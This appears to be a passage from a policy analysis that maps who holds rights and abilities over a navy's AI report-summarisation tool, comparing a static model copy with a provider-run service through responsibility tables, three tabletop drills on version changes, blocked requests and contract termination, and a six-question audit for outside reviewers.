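| Accepting the security risk | Authorising official | Authorising official | Provider, integrator, host | Authorising official | Blind |
| Checking summaries for errors | Head of analysis | Head of analysis | Navy, integrator, provider | Head of analysis | None |
| Enforcing the provider's usage limit | Provider | Provider | Navy, integrator, provider | Provider | None |
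| Correcting a fault in the model | Provider | Provider | Navy, integrator, provider | Provider | None |
| Suspending the tool | Head of analysis | All four parties | All four parties | Head of analysis | None |
| Approving a new use | Head of analysis | Head of analysis | Navy, integrator | Head of analysis | None |
| Ending the model contract | Provider, integrator | Provider, integrator | All four parties | Integrator | None |

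The authorising official's row now shows a blind spot. The official sees the test results before signing, but the provider can change a filter the next day without telling the navy. The official is then responsible for a system that differs from the one documented in the file.

### What the counts show

| | Static copy | Provider-run service |
|---|---|---|
| Split rows | 5 | 2 |
| Blind rows | 2 | 1 |
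| Total | 7 | 3 |
| Rows where the provider has the ability to act | 2 | 7 |

The service has the lower total mainly because the provider has gained power. The provider can now enforce its own usage limit and take the model out of use, which removes two splits. A third disappears because the right to change the filters has moved from the navy to the provider, which also operates them. If the provider's name were in all 48 cells, both counts would be zero and the navy would control nothing.

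Some splits also matter more than others. Three of the five in the static version are ordinary delegation, where the navy decides something and a company it pays carries it out. The version row is split in both tables, but the risk is greater in the service, where only the contract prevents the provider from replacing the model without the navy's consent.

The counts also leave out an ability that nobody has authorised. The service provider can suspend the tool, although only the head of analysis has the right to. The White House memorandum addresses this kind of power. Besides material changes, it covers a company's ability to block, disable or degrade a system its users depend on. The wording leaves unclear whether government approval would excuse these acts, as it does material changes. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reads the ban on disabling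 models as having that exception. On the stricter reading, the provider shouldn't be able to switch off the service at all, and a navy lawyer would have to decide whether a contractual promise not to do so is enough.

Small changes to the contracts also affect the totals. A draft General Services Administration clause for civilian purchases, summarised by the law firm McGuireWoods, set an "eyes off" standard that limits human review of government data. If the navy adopted a strict version, the service provider's staff could no longer read the prompts, so the rows on refusals and model faults would become blind and the service's total would rise to five. If the navy sent the provider of the static copy regular unclassified reports of refusals and errors, the same two rows would no longer be blind for the static copy, and its total would fall to five.

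The totals are most useful for comparing two versions of the same table, since anyone can lower a count by merging rows. They also don't measure how well the model summarises or how predictable it is.

### Drill 1: the provider offers a new version

CoSAI schedules tabletop exercises and tests of vendor coordination for the third month of implementing its framework. The navy and its suppliers could run these three drills in an afternoon.

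In the first, the provider announces a version that handles long reports better. With a static copy, the parties act in this order:

1. The provider delivers the new version to the integrator and describes what has changed.
2. The integrator installs it beside the old one, on machines that the host sets aside.
3. The head of analysis has a few analysts put the same 200 questions to both versions.
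4. The authorising official decides how much of the security review to repeat, and signs.
5. The head of analysis chooses the new version, and the integrator moves the analysts over.

The drill stalls at step four. The head of analysis has the right to choose the version but can't exercise it until the authorising official signs, and the official has a long queue of other systems and no deadline. The counts don't show this because the navy is counted as one party.

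With the service, the provider installs the new version itself, but the same two officials still have to agree. The provider has to keep the old version running for one slow customer and will want to retire it after a few months.

A decision deadline fixes both versions. The official gets 60 days to approve the change or refuse it with written reasons, and the old version stays in use until then. The service provider also promises to keep the old version running for 90 days after a refusal, so the parties can fix the cause. A deadline doesn't give the official more staff, but an overdue decision is easier to raise with a superior than a vague delay.

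### Drill 2: a safeguard blocks a lawful request

An analyst asks for a summary of twelve reports on a militia's sea mines. The request is harmless, but one report describes a fuse in detail, and the tool puts that description into the prompt. The analyst gets an error message instead of a summary.

With a static copy, the analyst reports the problem to the integrator, which checks its log. If one of the integrator's own filters blocked the prompt, the head of analysis orders an exception and the integrator makes it that afternoon. If the model refused, neither the head of analysis nor the integrator can change that, but the integrator can summarise the other eleven reports and the analyst can read the twelfth. Military subjects can easily trigger refusals in public models. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

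The drill stalls when somebody tries to report the prompt to the provider, because the prompt is secret. The fix is to name someone in the office of the head of analysis to rewrite such cases without the secret details and send them to the provider. The provider may then train a later version to accept them. As a precedent, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* states that the company built those models on direct feedback from government customers.

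With the service, the integrator's log shows only that no answer came back. The integrator asks the provider, whose cleared staff find that a weapons filter stopped the prompt. They consider the fuse description too dangerous to process. The head of analysis replies that reading about an enemy's mines is lawful and is the analysts' job.

At this point nobody can overrule the provider, and the navy has no contract with it. Any disputes procedure in the navy's agreement binds only the navy and the integrator. The provider could avoid the deadlock by promising to adjust its settings on request, as Axios reported Google had done. OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers, and Pentagon policy and operational staff. Such a group could agree on general categories of request, but would be far too slow to resolve one analyst's question.

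The contract term suggested earlier would fix this. It makes the provider's blocks final for a short agreed list and lets a named official have any other block lifted within an hour. The navy would need that promise from the provider, either directly or through the integrator's contract. The error message should also show whether a filter or the model stopped the request, so the analyst knows whom to call.

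This repair leaves the analysts better off, although it raises the service's total from three to four. The head of analysis gains the right to have filters changed, but only the provider can change them, so the filter row becomes split.

### Drill 3: the provider gives 180 days' notice

The provider decides to stop supplying the model and sends notice to the integrator. The two maps lead to much the same schedule:

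| Days after notice | Who acts | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | Integrator | Tries to change the provider's mind, then tells the navy |
| 14–35 | Head of analysis, contracting officer | Decide to replace the model and find the money |
| 35–80 | Integrator | Chooses another model with the navy and agrees a licence |
| 80–110 | Integrator | Adapts the instructions and connections |
| 110–140 | Head of analysis | Has analysts write test questions and compare summaries |
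| 140–185 | Authorising official | Reviews the change and accepts the risk |
| 185–195 | Head of analysis | Approves the new model for the analysts' work |

With these invented durations, the replacement is ready 15 days late. With a static copy, the tool still works on day 181, but the licence has ended, so the head of analysis has to suspend it or use it without permission. With the service, the provider switches the model off and the analysts go back to reading the reports themselves.

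The first delay comes from the chain of contracts. The integrator has a commercial reason to try to keep the provider before telling the navy, and the navy has no other way to find out. If the provider had to notify the navy on the same day, the work would finish on day 181, still one day late. Writing a set of test questions in advance would save about 20 more days and bring the finish to day 161. The contracts should also extend the licence or the service for a fixed period in case something else is delayed.

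The navy should list what depends on the model before any notice arrives. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" only on 2 March, three days after the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

The drill also shows that both tables omit the decision about where the analysts' requests go if the model is unavailable and whether a second model may handle them. This decision is the routing element of Wei and Shu's scheme. It needs a thirteenth row, in which the head of analysis holds the right and the integrator holds the ability.

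### A test for an outside reviewer

A cleared inspector from outside the navy can check whether the division is complete without deciding whether it is wise. It passes if the parties can answer all six of these questions with a named office and a record to prove it:

1. Do the parties agree on the map? The reviewer picks three rows and asks each organisation separately who holds the right. Different answers mean that a row is still in dispute.
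2. What supports each entry? Suitable evidence includes a contract clause, a system setting or a test result. A company's description of its own powers isn't enough. For OpenAI's Pentagon service, the reviewer would need to read the "System Oversight" section that The Intercept received fully redacted.
3. Can staff reconstruct one summary from last month? They should be able to produce the model version, the source reports and the filters in force that day. Wei and Shu call this traceability and treat it as a condition of human authority.
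4. How does news reach the answerable party in each blind row? The reviewer asks for the last report it received and the date. A reporting duty that has never produced a report may not be working.
5. Can the navy stop the tool while its usual operator is away? The reviewer should watch somebody do it. CoSAI doesn't require such tests for tools that people start by hand, which would probably exempt this one. But a summary that leaves out an urgent warning can do harm even though an analyst asked for it.
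6. Is any decision missing? The reviewer describes an event that the drills did not cover, such as the integrator going bankrupt, and asks who would act first. If two offices name themselves, or nobody does, the map needs another row.
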